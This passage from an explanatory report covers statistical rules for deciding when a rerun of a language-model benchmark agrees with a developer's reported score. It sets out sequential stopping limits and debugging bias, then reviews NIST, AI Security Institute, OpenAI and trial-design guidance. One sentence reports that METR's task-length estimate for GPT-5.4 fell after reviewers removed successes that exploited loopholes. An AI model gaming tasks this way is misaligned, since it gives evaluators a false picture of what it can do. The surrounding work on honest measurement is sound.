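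gap ± SE × √((1 + SE²/τ²) × (2 ln 20 + ln(1 + τ²/SE²)))

where τ is the standard deviation of the gaps that the checker would expect if there were one. The checker has to fix τ in advance. A poor choice makes the interval wider but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose the developer's 30% comes from a run long enough that its noise is negligible. The checker runs the 40 questions five times and gets 15, 15, 14, 10 and 11 correct answers. The table shows the running gap and the gap each method requires, with τ set at 10 points.

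| Passes completed | Running gap | 1.96 standard errors | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Always-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 10.7 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 7.6 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 6.7 points | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 points | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

With the ordinary cut-off, the checker would have stopped after the third pass and reported a disagreement. None of the other methods would have flagged the score, and by the fifth pass the gap was only 1.0 standard error.

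Planned interim looks can save a lot of machine time when the rerun and reported scores are far apart. If the true gap were 15 points, the O'Brien-Fleming limits would end the rerun within two passes about 74% of the time. Always-valid intervals suit a checker who can't say when the work will end, but they require a larger gap to show disagreement. After five passes, the interval used here requires a gap more than 1.5 times as large as a single planned test would.

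In the original worked example, the verdict can depend on the plan. Suppose both sides had run their five attempts per question one pass at a time, compared scores after each pass, and first seen a large gap after the fifth. That gap, at 2.3 standard errors, would count as a disagreement under the O'Brien-Fleming limits but not under Pocock's.

When the developer's run is short and only the checker adds attempts, the same noise in the reported score affects every test. Successive results are therefore more alike, and repeated testing raises the false alarm rate less. If each side made five attempts per question and the checker then made another five, testing both times at 1.96 standard errors would produce about 7% false alarms. The standard limits need recalculating in such cases, which statistical software can do.

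Debugging can bias a rerun even when no formal test is used. The network's guide advises comparing a few early results with the developer's scores, which is a sensible way to find a badly configured server. With five questions and five attempts on each side, however, the gap would have to be about 27 points to be detectable with 80% power. A checker who looks for bugs only when the scores differ will also fix the mistakes that cause disagreement and miss those that cause agreement. It is safer to finish debugging first, then discard the trial results and start the planned rerun.

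### What current guidance asks for

NIST released the initial draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated tests of language models, on 30 January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The network's guide still cited the initial draft in July, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, announces a separate draft.

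According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), the AI 800-2 draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft treats the number of repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also distinguishes sampling noise from question-selection variation and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task in their own work. They also ask for the variance between runs on each task, which would give anyone checking a score the noise estimate that most developers leave out. Neither these two accounts nor NIST's own summary mentions a rule for deciding when a rerun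 agrees with the reported score.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guide as the network's first. The guide recommends making several attempts per question, using power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It also recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Those records would let a checker see how many results a developer had to choose from. The glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. However, the guide does not cover how to interpret results, and the closest it comes to defining agreement is the phrase "broadly consistent".

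OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) concentrates on whether a test measures what it claims to. It asks evaluators to report the number of attempts and retries, the budget, and the harness (OpenAI's word for the scaffold). Comparisons between models should use a shared harness or a set chosen "up front". The playbook doesn't ask for intervals or a minimum number of repeats, and doesn't say when two results agree. It does show how much a score can depend on which successes count. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that exploited loopholes. If the developer and the checker decided separately which successes to count, after seeing their results, they could easily disagree about the same model.

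*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers a different kind of study, but its guidance comes closer to what a rerun needs. It tells researchers to set thresholds for practical significance before the analysis, publish the analysis plan with its version history, and report any deviations from the plan. For a rerun, the practical threshold would be the tolerance, and the plan would also name the agreement rule, the scores to check and the stopping point. A checker who follows only the network's guide and OpenAI's playbook can still see the eight-point gap first and then choose a rule that accepts or rejects it.
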